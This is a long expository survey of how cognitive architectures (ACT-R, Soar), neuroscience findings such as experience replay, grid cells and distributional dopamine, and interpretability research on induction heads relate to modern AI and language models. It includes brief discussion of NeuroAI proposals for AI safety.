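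In another test, people took an average of 445 milliseconds to classify a tone aloud and 279 to press a key for the position of a mark on a screen. When they did both tasks at once, the times barely changed, to 456 and 283. ACT-R reproduces this result even though it allows only one rule to fire at a time, because hearing the tone takes longer than seeing the mark, and the two tasks rarely need the rule system at the same moment. Psychologists continued to argue about whether the mind has a bottleneck like ACT-R's one-rule limit.

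In *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, Laird (2022) traces the differences between the architectures to their goals. ACT-R is primarily for modelling people, and Soar is primarily for building capable agents, though researchers have used each for both. Soar's working memory has no size limit, which makes complex agents easier to write but human lapses of short-term memory harder to reproduce. Soar learns a rule from one episode, whereas ACT-R has to relearn a rule several times before using it. To match human learning closely, Laird's group had to change Soar so that it also needed repetition. Conversely, people who use ACT-R for real-world applications often add task-specific buffers. Capabilities engineering and research on understanding minds therefore led people to change the same software in different ways, decades before the same problem arose with language models.

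### Simulated pilots and algebra lessons

The US military wanted simulated pilots that trainees couldn't tell from human ones, because people soon learn to exploit a crude opponent's habits. A theory of human thinking looked like a good starting point, and from 1992 researchers at the University of Michigan and the University of Southern California built TacAir-Soar with money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *Automated intelligent pilots for combat flight simulation* (Jones, Laird et al., 1999) reports that the software could fly most US fixed-wing missions and take new orders in flight. In a 1997 training exercise, it flew all the simulated US fixed-wing aircraft for 48 hours without a break. The software went to a Navy site and an Air Force site, and a company, Soar Technology, was formed to bring it into wider military use.

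Jones and colleagues call the advance mainly one of scale and integration. They give no measure of whether trainees learned more. They also do not single out learning among the system's abilities, although the project originally aimed to create pilots that learn from experience and share human weaknesses as well as strengths. The military mostly got Soar's way of organising goals and rules.

ACT-R's best-known application began as an experiment on the theory. Anderson, Corbett and colleagues (1995), in *Cognitive Tutors*, recall that they started building teaching software in 1983 mainly to learn how people acquire skills, and only secondarily to help schools. If a skill consists of if-then rules, teaching the rules one by one should work. Their software contains rules for solving a problem correctly and rules for common mistakes, and it tries to match each of the student's steps to one of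 them. In one programming exercise, the student must list the numbers from 1 to a given value by counting down. If the student starts the counter at 1, the step matches a faulty rule, and the tutor explains that the starting value must come from the function's input. In the best cases, students took a third as long to reach the same level as they did with ordinary teaching. The tutors worked better when they were presented as tools than when they imitated a human teacher.

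The algebra version spread through American schools and was eventually tested in a large randomised trial. The Institute of Education Sciences' summary, *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra One Implemented at Scale*, covers results from 54 high schools and 68 middle schools. In the first year the software made no significant difference. In the second year, high-school students who used it scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher, enough to move a student from the 50th to the 58th percentile. The estimate for middle schools was similar but could have been due to chance.

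This is a real benefit, and the evidence for it is stronger than for most educational software. It is weaker evidence for ACT-R, because the schools received a whole curriculum, with textbooks and teacher training, and nobody tested the rest without the cognitive model. Anderson and colleagues also describe their design principles as only loosely based on the theory. Software can match a student's steps to a list of rules without ACT-R's 50-millisecond cycles or activation equation.

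### Why the deep-learning systems owed them little

The systems that led AI after 2012 needed almost nothing from these architectures. AlexNet classified images from their pixels, a task ACT-R had deliberately left out. ACT-R's vision module models what a person chooses to look at and how long the look takes, but not how light on the retina becomes an object. Soar is likewise based on the hypothesis that the important regularities lie above the level of neurons.

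The way Soar and ACT-R learn was a bigger obstacle. Chunking, Soar's learning mechanism, turns reasoning that an agent can already do slowly into a rule that does it fast, but it can't extract knowledge from a million labelled photographs. Soar still has no automatic way to learn general facts, so somebody must load them or write rules for storing them, and matching rules takes more computation as working memory grows. Backpropagation, by contrast, could use as much data and computing power as engineers could buy. Soar and ACT-R may still be right about how people reason, but engineers had no way to make them more capable by adding data.

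Language models have recently started to do the missing programming work. In *NL2GenSym* (2025), a language model writes Soar rules from descriptions in ordinary language, and *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (2026) tests how well language models translate programs between the two architectures. Here, as in the dopamine work, the engineering helps the older research programme.

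### The vocabulary returns

A language agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly, lets it use tools such as web search, and feeds the results into the next call. By 2023 there were many such agents, with different names for their parts. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (CoALA, 2023) proposed a common description that drew openly on Soar and related architectures. In this description, an agent has a working memory for the task at hand, an episodic memory for past experiences, a semantic memory for facts and a procedural memory for skills, which includes the model's own weights. In each cycle it proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out. The robot in the earlier blocks example follows the same sequence.

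*The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) says CoALA became the standard reference for agent memory, but criticizes it for naming different types of memory without making them work differently. A fact should stay until better evidence replaces it, while the memory of a conversation should fade unless it turns out to matter, but CoALA puts both in long-term memory without specifying different rules for how they change. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) notes that CoALA doesn't prescribe chunking and relies on prompts where ACT-R uses activation formulas.

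A framework for describing agents can be vague, so the agents themselves are the better test. In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (2026) compared ten older architectures with eight general agent frameworks and 42 specialised systems. For each mechanism, they asked what information it uses, what triggers it, what it then controls and whether the outcome changes later behaviour. They gave no weight to shared labels, and they recorded separately whether the builders had documented drawing on the older work.

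| Original mechanism | Closest match in language agents | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| ACT-R: activation sets both the chance and the speed of recall, and a separate utility guides action | Systems that learn from results which memories to keep, fetch or delete | Any single rule that ties recall time to the value of acting |
| Soar: a particular kind of failure opens a protected substate | Some systems classify errors and choose a recovery, and others can branch and undo steps | One system that does all of this together |
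| Soar: chunking turns the solution into a rule with exact conditions | Agents that reuse lessons from earlier failures | The conditions under which a lesson is safe to reuse |

Fan and Lan conclude that many of today's systems have working counterparts to the old mechanisms, but that their builders often arrived at them independently. Among the closest matches they list, only agents with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions have a documented line of descent, and that design belongs to neither Soar nor ACT-R. One person did the coding, and the codes are provisional. Fan and Lan also looked for the most advanced example of each mechanism, so their results don't show how common the mechanisms are, and ordinary agents are probably less like the originals.

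Occasionally, an agent does use the actual mechanisms of a cognitive architecture. *CogRec* (2025) describes a recommendation system that runs Soar itself. When Soar reaches an impasse, it queries a language model, and chunking turns the answer into a permanent rule so the system needn't repeat the query. The risk is that bad answers become permanent too. Most agents, though, have taken only a set of names and a useful checklist of parts from cognitive architecture. Fan and Lan don't claim that adding the missing mechanisms would improve performance, but they list experiments that could test this.

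### Prediction and explanation

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built Centaur, a model that predicts a person's next choice in a psychology experiment, and presented it as a step towards the unified theory that Newell had asked for. They took Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments written out as text, with more than ten million choices by more than 60,000 people in tasks such as gambling, memory and learning. *Nature* published the work in 2025.

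For participants who were not in its training data, Centaur predicted choices better than the specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments compared. Its average error, measured as negative log-likelihood, was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the specialised models. This means Centaur typically gave the choice a person made a probability of about 64%, and the specialised models about 57%. Centaur also predicted choices well when cover stories were altered and in some kinds of task absent from its training. After training, its internal activity also predicted human brain scans better. The original Llama, with no training on the experiments, scored 0.58, almost level with the specialised models. Some of Centaur's success therefore comes from ordinary text, which is full of people describing what they do.

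Critics answered that matching people's choices doesn't show that a model makes them in the same way. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes this objection. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues tested Centaur on tasks where human limits are well known. It could recall 256 digits, while people manage about seven, and it would give a reaction time of one millisecond. ACT-R fails in many ways, but it can't produce a reaction time that short because a single rule takes 50 milliseconds.

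*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, by Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues, makes the broader case against treating such models as theories. They want AI to supply concepts, proofs and simulations that help people build theories of the mind, as it did for Newell and Simon. They object to the idea that engineers are on the way to building a human-like mind and that the product will explain the original. In an article from Radboud University, van Rooij and Guest draw a comparison with tide tables, which people used to predict the tides long before they knew what caused them, and which nobody thinks explain the tides.

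Van Rooij and colleagues also offer a mathematical proof that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable, meaning that the computation needed grows far faster than the size of the problem. They infer that any system built soon will be a decoy. Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, replied that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data and ignores the built-in biases of particular learning systems, which allow them to learn from real data at all. His objection seems right, but it doesn't answer the point about tide tables, because a system could behave exactly like a person and still be as hard to understand as one.

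Other researchers think AI models can do more for psychology than a tide table could. Yovel (2025), a psychologist at Tel Aviv University, argues that AI now provides working models of the processes psychologists study, because it produces human-like representations of complex things such as faces, which earlier methods could not. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), replying to 25 commentaries on their article about linguistics and language models, reject the "String Statistics Strawman", the idea that researchers can learn nothing interesting about language from a model trained on strings of words. Researchers can also examine and alter a network's internal workings.

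Binz and colleagues also reply that Centaur can be used to find out what existing theories miss. They took an experiment in which people choose between two products using expert ratings, and had another language model describe a likely strategy. They turned this strategy into a simple formula, which predicted the choices less well than Centaur did. Then they looked at the choices that only Centaur predicted correctly, and revised the formula until it did about as well. The revised formula is their explanation of the choices, and a psychologist can read it and test it on new people.

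## Neuroscience inside industrial AI laboratories, 2010–2026

Psychologists built Soar and ACT-R at universities, and AI companies later took little from them beyond vocabulary. Neuroscience was better placed to influence AI companies, because a neuroscientist ran one of the leading ones. Demis Hassabis finished a doctorate on memory and imagination at University College London in 2009. The next year he, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, a London company that set out to build artificial general intelligence and hired neuroscientists to help. Google bought it in 2014.

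### DeepMind's case for studying brains

*Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) argued that better knowledge of brains could play "a vital role" in building intelligent machines. According to the paper, probably very few of the vast number of possible designs for such a machine would work, so engineers should look closely at the only working example they have. The team was interested in what the brain computes and by what procedure, rather than in copying its cells and synapses. They treated biological plausibility only as a guide, since "from an engineering perspective, what works is ultimately all that matters".

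*AI and Neuroscience* (Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick, 2017), a summary for DeepMind's website, called the exchange between the two fields "a virtuous circle" and described two uses of neuroscience for AI. Neuroscience could inspire new algorithms, and it could validate existing ones. On this view, if neuroscientists find that the brain runs an algorithm engineers already have, engineers should keep working on it even when its results disappoint.

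Dates help separate inspiration from validation, because a finding about the brain can only have inspired an algorithm that came later. Hassabis and colleagues mostly claimed inspiration. They added that engineers sometimes drew on neuroscience without saying so, which may well be true but makes their claim of inspiration hard to refute.

### Experience replay

Their clearest example was experience replay, a part of DQN, the DeepMind program that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. DQN's network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s. After each move it has a reward r and a new situation s′, and it adjusts its estimate towards

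r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

This is temporal-difference learning again, with the next prediction taken from the best available action a′.

Training a network on each frame as it arrives works poorly because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and depend on the player's recent actions. In Breakout, the player slides a paddle to return a ball. If the network favours moving left, most of the following frames show the paddle on the left. The network adjusts to those and loses what it had learned about playing on the right. DQN therefore stores its last million moves and, after every fourth action, trains on 32 of them chosen at random. It uses each move about eight times, alongside moves from different moments in play.

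Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind tested what replay contributed by switching it off in five games.

| Game | Score with replay | Score without replay |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 317 | 10 |
| Enduro | 1,006 | 142 |
| River Raid | 7,447 | 2,868 |
| Seaquest | 2,894 | 1,003 |
| Space Invaders | 1,089 | 373 |

Replay mattered a great deal, and Hassabis and colleagues wrote that theories of how the brain's memory systems interact had "directly inspired" it. According to the best known of these theories, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, records an experience after a single exposure. It replays the recording during sleep and rest, and the cortex gradually learns from the replays. Hassabis and colleagues described DQN's store of moves as "a very primitive hippocampus".

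The dates don't fit well with the idea that experience replay came from the hippocampal theory. Long-Ji Lin, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, published experience replay under that name in 1992. He wanted simulated robots to learn from fewer trials, since real experience is slow and expensive to collect. James McClelland and two colleagues published the hippocampal theory in 1995. It was partly an answer to an engineering problem, which is that neural networks trained on one task and then another tend to forget the first. Mnih's original DQN paper of 2013 credited Lin and did not mention the hippocampus. The version in *Nature* two years later called replay "biologically inspired". By then Hassabis and Dharshan Kumaran, who had both studied the hippocampus, had joined as authors.

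Neuroscience may still have made people at DeepMind more confident in replay, which would count as validation. The engineering then diverged from the biology. Hassabis and colleagues noted that DQN improves when it replays highly rewarding events more often, as the hippocampus seems to. But the method they cited, by Tom Schaul and colleagues, favours moves with a large prediction error, whether or not they brought a reward. DQN had used its memory to get the varied mixture of frames it needed. In 2016 Mnih's team dropped the memory and got that variety by running many copies of a game in parallel.

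### Attention and protected weights

Attention would be a bigger contribution from neuroscience, because transformers depend on it. Hassabis and colleagues pointed out that primates look at one part of a scene after another, and that this had inspired networks that take a series of "glimpses" of an image. They also connected attention with progress in machine translation. Murray goes further in *The promise of NeuroAI*, saying that neuroscientists discovered the attention mechanism and that computer scientists then rediscovered and popularized it.

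The attention mechanism used in machine translation, however, was a rediscovery rather than a borrowing from neuroscience. Dzmitry Bahdanau, who introduced it in 2014 with Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio, later recalled that the idea came partly from school translation exercises, in which he looked back and forth between the two texts. Bengio suggested the word "attention" late in the writing of the paper. The mechanism also works differently from biological attention. An animal attends to one thing so that it can process less of everything else, while a transformer compares each token with every earlier one and spends computation on every comparison. The glimpse networks were much closer to the biology, but engineers used them much less.

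Elastic weight consolidation has a better claim. When mice learn a task, some of their synapses grow and become harder to change, and if researchers reverse this growth the mice forget. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind wanted networks to protect old skills in a similar way. A network that has learned task A and is now learning task B minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

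Here L_B is the loss on task B, θᵢ* is the value of weight i after training on task A, and Fᵢ measures how sensitive the network's answers on task A are to that weight. λ sets how important task A is relative to task B. If two weights with sensitivities of 10 and 0.1 each move by 0.5, the first adds 1.25λ to the total loss and the second adds 0.0125λ, so the network learns task B mostly by changing weights that have little effect on task A.

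The mouse findings came first, and DeepMind's team cited them. But one can also derive the formula from probability theory, by treating what the network learned from task A as prior knowledge and approximating it with a bell curve around θ*. In tests on a series of ten Atari games, the method greatly reduced forgetting but didn't perform as well as ten separate networks. Language model developers more often avoid forgetting by mixing some of the old data into the new.

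### Grid cells

In 2005 May-Britt Moser, Edvard Moser and their colleagues in Norway described neurons in the rat's entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, that fire when the animal is at regularly spaced places. The places form a triangular lattice, so researchers call these neurons grid cells. Such a pattern could help an animal work out the direction and distance to a goal. Hassabis and colleagues also thought grid codes might organise abstract knowledge, though they warned that the evidence was thin.

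In 2018, Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind and University College London trained a neural network to track its position from its speed and turning alone. At each step it had to predict the activity of simulated place cells, which fire when an animal is in one location, and head-direction cells, which fire when it faces one direction. About a quarter of the 512 units in one layer developed grid-like patterns, although the training did not specify them. The team then added this network to a program that learned to find goals in virtual mazes. The program did better than an expert human player and took shortcuts when doors opened, which comparison programs did not do. Silencing the grid-like units hurt the program's navigation more than silencing other units.

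The result seemed to support both of DeepMind's uses for neuroscience, because the brain's solution had appeared by itself in a network trained for the same task, and it was useful. But in 2022 Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks to track position, to test how much depended on the training set-up. Most of the networks learned the task, but few developed grid cells. The cells appeared mainly when the simulated place cells had a zone of excitation inside a ring of inhibition, with the sizes of these zones in a narrow range.

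There is a mathematical reason for this. Targets of that shape favour patterns that repeat at one particular spacing. Adding three waves with this spacing, at 60 degrees to one another, produces a triangular lattice:

g(x) = cos(k₁·x) + cos(k₂·x) + cos(k₃·x)

The vectors kⱼ set the direction and spacing of the waves, and x is the position. So a network can produce grids because of how its designers described place cells, even if tracking position doesn't require them. Schaeffer's team concluded that researchers had effectively built the grids in. Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had worked out much of this mathematics, replied that their theory had predicted when grids should and shouldn't appear, and that the sweep had mostly tried settings where the theory predicted none.

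Neither side disputes that Banino's program navigated well. But a network can track position without grid cells, and grid-like units haven't become a standard part of navigation software.

### Distributional reinforcement learning

Ordinary temporal-difference learning gives the same value, 5, to an action that always earns 5 points and one that earns 0 or 10 with equal chance. In 2017 Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos at DeepMind had a network predict the whole distribution of future reward by assigning probabilities to 51 possible totals. It still chose the action with the highest average, but its median score across 57 Atari games was 178% of a human player's, compared with 79% for DQN. One likely reason is that predicting a distribution gives the network more to learn from at each step.

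This work came out of mathematics and engineering, with precedents in operations research from the 1970s and 1980s. Afterwards, Dabney and others at DeepMind asked whether the brain did something similar. Dopamine neurons were already known for signalling prediction errors, and the usual theory was that they all signal the same one. The team proposed instead that each neuron has its own prediction Vᵢ, and that it learns at different speeds from good and bad surprises:

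Vᵢ changes by αᵢ⁺δᵢ if δᵢ is positive, and by αᵢ⁻δᵢ if it is negative

Here δᵢ is the reward minus Vᵢ. For the action that earns 0 or 10, the prediction settles where the average upward and downward changes cancel:

½ αᵢ⁺ (10 − Vᵢ) = ½ αᵢ⁻ Vᵢ

which gives Vᵢ = 10 αᵢ⁺ / (αᵢ⁺ + αᵢ⁻). A neuron that learns equally from both settles at 5. If it learns four times as fast from good surprises, it settles at 8, and if it learns four times as fast from bad ones, at 2. A reward of 6 would then excite the first and third neurons and inhibit the second. Together the predictions describe the spread of rewards, which no single average can do.

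Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard had recorded dopamine neurons in mice that received drops of juice of seven different sizes. Some neurons did respond to a drop as if it were better than expected, while others responded to it as if it were worse. The neurons with higher predictions also tended to respond more steeply to good surprises, as the theory requires. Dabney and colleagues published the result in *Nature* in 2020.

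This is good evidence about dopamine, and a case of validation in the 2017 sense. The algorithm was already three years old, so the evidence can't have helped to produce it. Engineers didn't need it to take the algorithm seriously either, because in late 2017 Matteo Hessel and colleagues at DeepMind had combined six improvements to DQN and removed them one at a time. The predicted distribution was among the three that mattered most, along with Schaul's version of replay.

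By that time DeepMind's researchers were describing influence in the other direction, from AI to neuroscience. Botvinick, Wang and colleagues wrote in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and Its Neuroscientific Implications* (2020) that powerful AI was "defining new research directions in neuroscience". Matthew Botvinick also co-wrote the 2017 paper. The claims in the two papers are compatible, but the 2020 claim is easier to support from DeepMind's own record.

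### How large is the debt?

In 2023, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory and 26 colleagues, including Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, argued that neuroscience had long been essential to progress in AI and should be again. They cited convolutional networks and learning from reward as examples. They conceded that most machine-learning research now builds on earlier machine learning, but they doubted that larger versions of existing systems would be enough. They argued that a small child, or even a simple animal, could deal with an unpredictable physical world far better than any machine. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal would have to behave like its living counterpart.

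Sam Gershman, a psychologist at Harvard, was sceptical. In a passage that Murray quotes, he wrote that the strongest constraints on algorithms come from "the structure of the problems that need to be solved". He also had a good historical argument. Sutton and Barto worked from largely the same animal experiments in 1981 and 1990, so if the experiments had been a powerful source of inspiration, they should have led to temporal-difference learning the first time. The difference by 1990 was that Sutton and Barto had clarified the engineering problem. Gershman thought engineers should look for convergence instead, because an engineer's algorithm is probably on the right track if neuroscientists find it in the brain. This is close to what Hassabis and colleagues called validation, and the dopamine result fits it well.

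Others grant that neuroscience once helped but think its importance has faded, because scaling up simple systems worked better than nearly all sceptics expected. Some neuroscientists agree that it has faded. In *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, Renato Duarte of the University of Coimbra writes that AI's recent achievements "owe neuroscience surprisingly little in their actual machinery and operating principles".

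Engineers were divided when Zador's group wrote. Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed language technology researchers in 2022, and only 17% agreed that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in their field. About 60% expected at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 to take clear inspiration from linguistics or cognitive science. The survey predates ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of what the same people would expect now.

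Zador's argument about the future is hard to settle from history because nobody knows what current methods would look like if researchers had spent as much on brain-inspired designs as on scaling transformers. But even if evolution has already found a solution, engineers still have to work out which details of the brain to copy. Nobody had found weight sharing, the most useful part of convolutional networks, in the cortex.

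### What citation studies count

Most of the large citation studies measure AI entering neuroscience rather than AI's use of neuroscience. Fontaine and colleagues found AI terms in about 3% of papers from 421 neuroscience journals. They left out conference proceedings and preprints, where AI researchers publish much of their work, so their sample would barely capture ideas that moved from neuroscience journals into machine-learning conference papers. The list of journals also included *Neurocomputing*, which one of their two databases classifies only as computer science. The share of papers with AI terms levelled off around 1995 and grew quickly after 2007, which matches the rise of deep learning and doesn't suggest that neuroscience was leading.

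*A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (Fontaine, 2025) used a language model to map the same papers by their titles and abstracts, and divided the map into nine regions. AI had developed especially alongside research on neurodegenerative diseases. The citations showed that AI methods introduced in one region mostly stayed there, so even within neuroscience AI did not spread as a general-purpose tool.

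Other counts also measure which tools neuroscientists use. *Quantitative Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Integration in Neuroscience* (2025) covers about 50,000 papers. The Transmitter's *Putting 50 years of neuroscience on the map* (2025) draws on nearly 350,000 abstracts, in which "deep learning" first appears in 2014. By 2024 the term appeared in 1.5% of abstracts, compared with 6.2% for Alzheimer's disease.

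Duarte's analysis is more useful here because he looked at exchange in both directions. Neuroscience takes mostly tools from AI, and much of what AI takes from neuroscience is classical concepts. He calls the connection real and growing, but narrow. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* page lists two replies. One is that the absolute number of brain-inspired AI papers is rising, and that current systems have features resembling supposed properties of the brain. The other is that citations may miss the influence people carry between the fields.

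The second reply is plausible, since citations can't show what Hassabis learned as a student. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) interviews David Sussillo about how neuroscience and AI have diverged. He is a computational neuroscientist who spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs. But hiring a neuroscientist doesn't necessarily mean using neuroscience, since companies may want neuroscientists for their strong mathematics and programming skills.

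### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025, Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, presented the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small brain-inspired network that appeared to beat much larger language models at abstract puzzles. HRM has 27 million weights in two connected modules. One module updates quickly and works on details, while the other updates once after every several steps of the first and sets the direction. Guan Wang and colleagues compared this design with the brain's hierarchy of regions and its slow and fast rhythms.

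On ARC-AGI-1, a test in which each puzzle gives a few examples of how one coloured grid turns into another, HRM scored 40.3% and OpenAI's o3-mini-high scored 34.5%. The comparison was uneven because HRM had trained on the example grids from the test puzzles, in many altered versions, and could do only the tasks it was trained on.

The ARC Prize team, which runs the test, ran HRM on puzzles it keeps hidden and got 32%. That was still impressive for such a small network, so the team tested which parts were responsible. Replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size changed the score by only about five percentage points. Most of the gain came from an outer loop that repeatedly feeds HRM's answer back in to improve it. The company had emphasised this loop much less. Training with one refinement instead of none raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight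 doubled the score. HRM still scored 31% on the public set when trained only on the test puzzles' own examples, compared with 41% when the other puzzles were included.

A few months later Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, simplified HRM further by replacing its two modules with a single network of 7 million weights, which scored 45%. HRM saves memory by passing its error signals back through only the last steps of its computation, a shortcut that Wang's team had defended partly because it seems more like something a brain could do. Jolicoeur-Martineau instead sent the signals back through a full round of steps, which raised accuracy on very hard sudoku puzzles from 56.5% to 87.4%.

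HRM was a useful invention, and the brain may well have inspired it. But other people could remove its most brain-like parts without making it worse, and in some cases removing them made it better.

### Work and money in 2026

Investors and companies are still interested in the brain, often because it learns from so little data. The start-up Flapping Airplanes opened in January 2026 with $180 million to look for ways to train models on far less data, and its founders cite the brain as proof that this is possible. The NeuroAI Workshop's *2nd International Workshop on Neuro for AI & AI for Neuro* (2026) lists Blake Richards, who studies principles common to brains and machines, as a research manager on Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team.

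Perhaps the nearest thing to a brain-inspired advance in language models is "nested learning", which Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google proposed in November 2025. They compared language models to patients who can't form new long-term memories, and built a model, Hope, whose parts update at different rates, as brain rhythms run at different speeds. Hope predicted text better than transformers of equal size, but the models had at most 1.3 billion weights, so it is unclear from this comparison whether the gain would last in a system hundreds of times larger. Learning after deployment is also the special topic of the NeuroAI Workshop's meeting planned for February 2027, where the organisers want to explore how inhibition and the layers of the cortex might improve transformers.

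Neuroscientists have gained more from AI's influence on their own field. In *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, Mineault (2026) reviews how well the predictions in a 2014 collection of essays held up. He had just returned from a meeting of the BRAIN Initiative, the large US research programme, and calls the mood there "febrile". Neuroscientists have better atlases, tools and models because they could build on AI's advances, but they also face unstable funding and the rapid advance of AI into science.

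### Neuroscience for AI safety

Patrick Mineault has also argued that studying brains could help to make AI safe. Humans are far from perfectly safe, but they cope with unfamiliar situations, usually understand what others want and often cooperate. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), which he wrote with 14 colleagues, assesses several ways to draw on brains for this purpose, including training AI systems on brain recordings, imitating animals' senses to build more robust ones, and using neuroscientists' methods to study artificial networks.

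There is some experimental support for the part about the senses. Changes to an image that are too small for a human to notice can make a network misclassify it. In 2020 Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues, mostly at MIT, put a fixed simulation of the primate visual cortex, including its random noise, in front of ordinary convolutional networks. This made the networks considerably more resistant to such changes, with little loss of accuracy on normal images. The experiment did not test whether a network would share human goals.

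Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, focuses on motives. He divides the brain into a large system that learns from experience, including the cortex, and a much smaller one, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that supplies innate drives such as hunger and probably the beginnings of sympathy. If future AI learns roughly as the cortex does, its designers will have to write an equivalent of these drives, and nobody knows how evolution produced the originals. *What AI can learn from hunger*, an essay on The Transmitter's list, makes the related point that a small set of wants keeps lasting control over a much larger cognitive system.

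Advocates of studying the brain for AI safety can't easily dismiss the objection that the same knowledge can be used to build stronger AI. Zador signed both the 2023 paper, which promoted brain research as a way to speed up AI, and the 2024 paper, which promoted it for safety. Hassabis and colleagues had likewise said that neuroscience would "accelerate and guide" AI research. Byrnes accepts the danger, but thinks that explaining how the cortex learns would mostly help people build powerful AI, while explaining the brain's drives would mostly help them control it. He considers this when deciding what to publish.

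The strength of the objection depends on whether engineers still need neuroscience. The record since 2010 mostly suggests that they don't. If so, studying brains for safety won't speed them up much, but proposals that rely on copying the brain's way of learning will also lose some of their appeal, because the most capable systems will work differently. Byrnes's proposal is less affected, since engineers who ignore the cortex still have to decide what goals their systems should have. But it assumes that researchers can study the brain's drives without learning much about the cortex, which may be hard because the drives act by guiding what the cortex learns.

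## From induction heads to new language model architectures, 2021–2026

Engineers who borrow from neuroscience have to turn a finding about cells into something a computer can run. Findings about language models need much less adapting, because engineers are trying to improve the same kind of system. The best-documented case of engineers absorbing this newer research is the path from induction heads to the H3 architecture. It began in December 2021, when a group at Anthropic studying very small transformers first described induction heads. By 2026 several of the largest openly available models had designs related to H3's, although the dates make the connection look closer than it is.

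### How two heads complete a pattern

Suppose a text begins "Ada Lovelace met Ada" and each word is one token. When the model predicts the fifth token, an induction head makes "Lovelace" more likely.

In the text "Ada Lovelace met Ada", a head in an earlier layer records at each token which token came before it. "Lovelace" carries the record "preceded by Ada", "met" carries "preceded by Lovelace", and the second "Ada" carries "preceded by met". The first "Ada" has nothing before it. In a later layer, the induction head makes a query from the current token, the second "Ada", and keys from these records. Only the key at "Lovelace" matches. If that match scores 5 and the other three positions score 0, the head puts e⁵/(e⁵ + 3), or about 98%, of its attention weight on "Lovelace". It then copies that token into the prediction.

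One layer isn't enough, because a head calculates each score from only two vectors, and in the first layer the vector for "Lovelace" contains no information about the "Ada" before it. Because the mechanism works for any tokens, Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by giving a model a random sequence, which it can't have memorised, followed by the same sequence again. They then check which heads attend to the right position and make the right token more likely.

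### What induction heads explain

The same group measured in-context learning by subtracting a model's loss on the 500th token of a text from its loss on the 50th. Early in training, the difference was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms). Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, it jumped to roughly 0.4, and it stayed there in models of very different sizes. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th.

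Induction heads formed during the same jump. On the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book, the model became much better at completing "The Dursleys" when the name came up again. It also became worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", as a copying mechanism would, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Two things can appear together without one causing the other, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. They let each head blend a token's key with the key of the token before it:

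kⱼ becomes σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

The number σ(α) lies between 0 and 1 and is learned in training. Blended keys let a single layer do the matching. With this change, one-layer models, which normally never make the jump, made it, and deeper models made it earlier. This is good evidence that induction heads are enough to produce the jump, but a large model could also have other mechanisms. In a model with 13 billion weights, the group found induction heads that did looser kinds of matching, including one that aligned words across English, French and German. The group selected these examples and did not disable heads in its full-scale models.

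In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) disabled a small number of induction heads in two models with 8 and 20 billion weights. Performance on abstract pattern tasks fell by up to about 32%, close to the level of random guessing. On language tasks, the models then got hardly any benefit from examples in the prompt.

But the heads they disabled may also have been doing something else. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads, which carry a compact code for the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. Adding this code to a model's activity can let the model do the task without any examples. The two sets of heads barely overlap, but heads that score high on one measure usually score fairly high on the other, so an experiment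 aimed at one set can easily damage the other.

When Yin and Steinhardt disabled induction heads but spared the strongest function vector heads, models with more than a billion weights lost no more accuracy than when random heads were disabled. Disabling function vector heads greatly reduced accuracy. On the 2022 measure, which compares predictions of early and late tokens, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in all but the smallest models, although the gap shrank as models grew. Much of the apparent conflict comes from using "in-context learning" to mean both doing a new task from a few examples and predicting later text better than earlier text. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same split, and finds that induction heads matter more the further the model is into a text.

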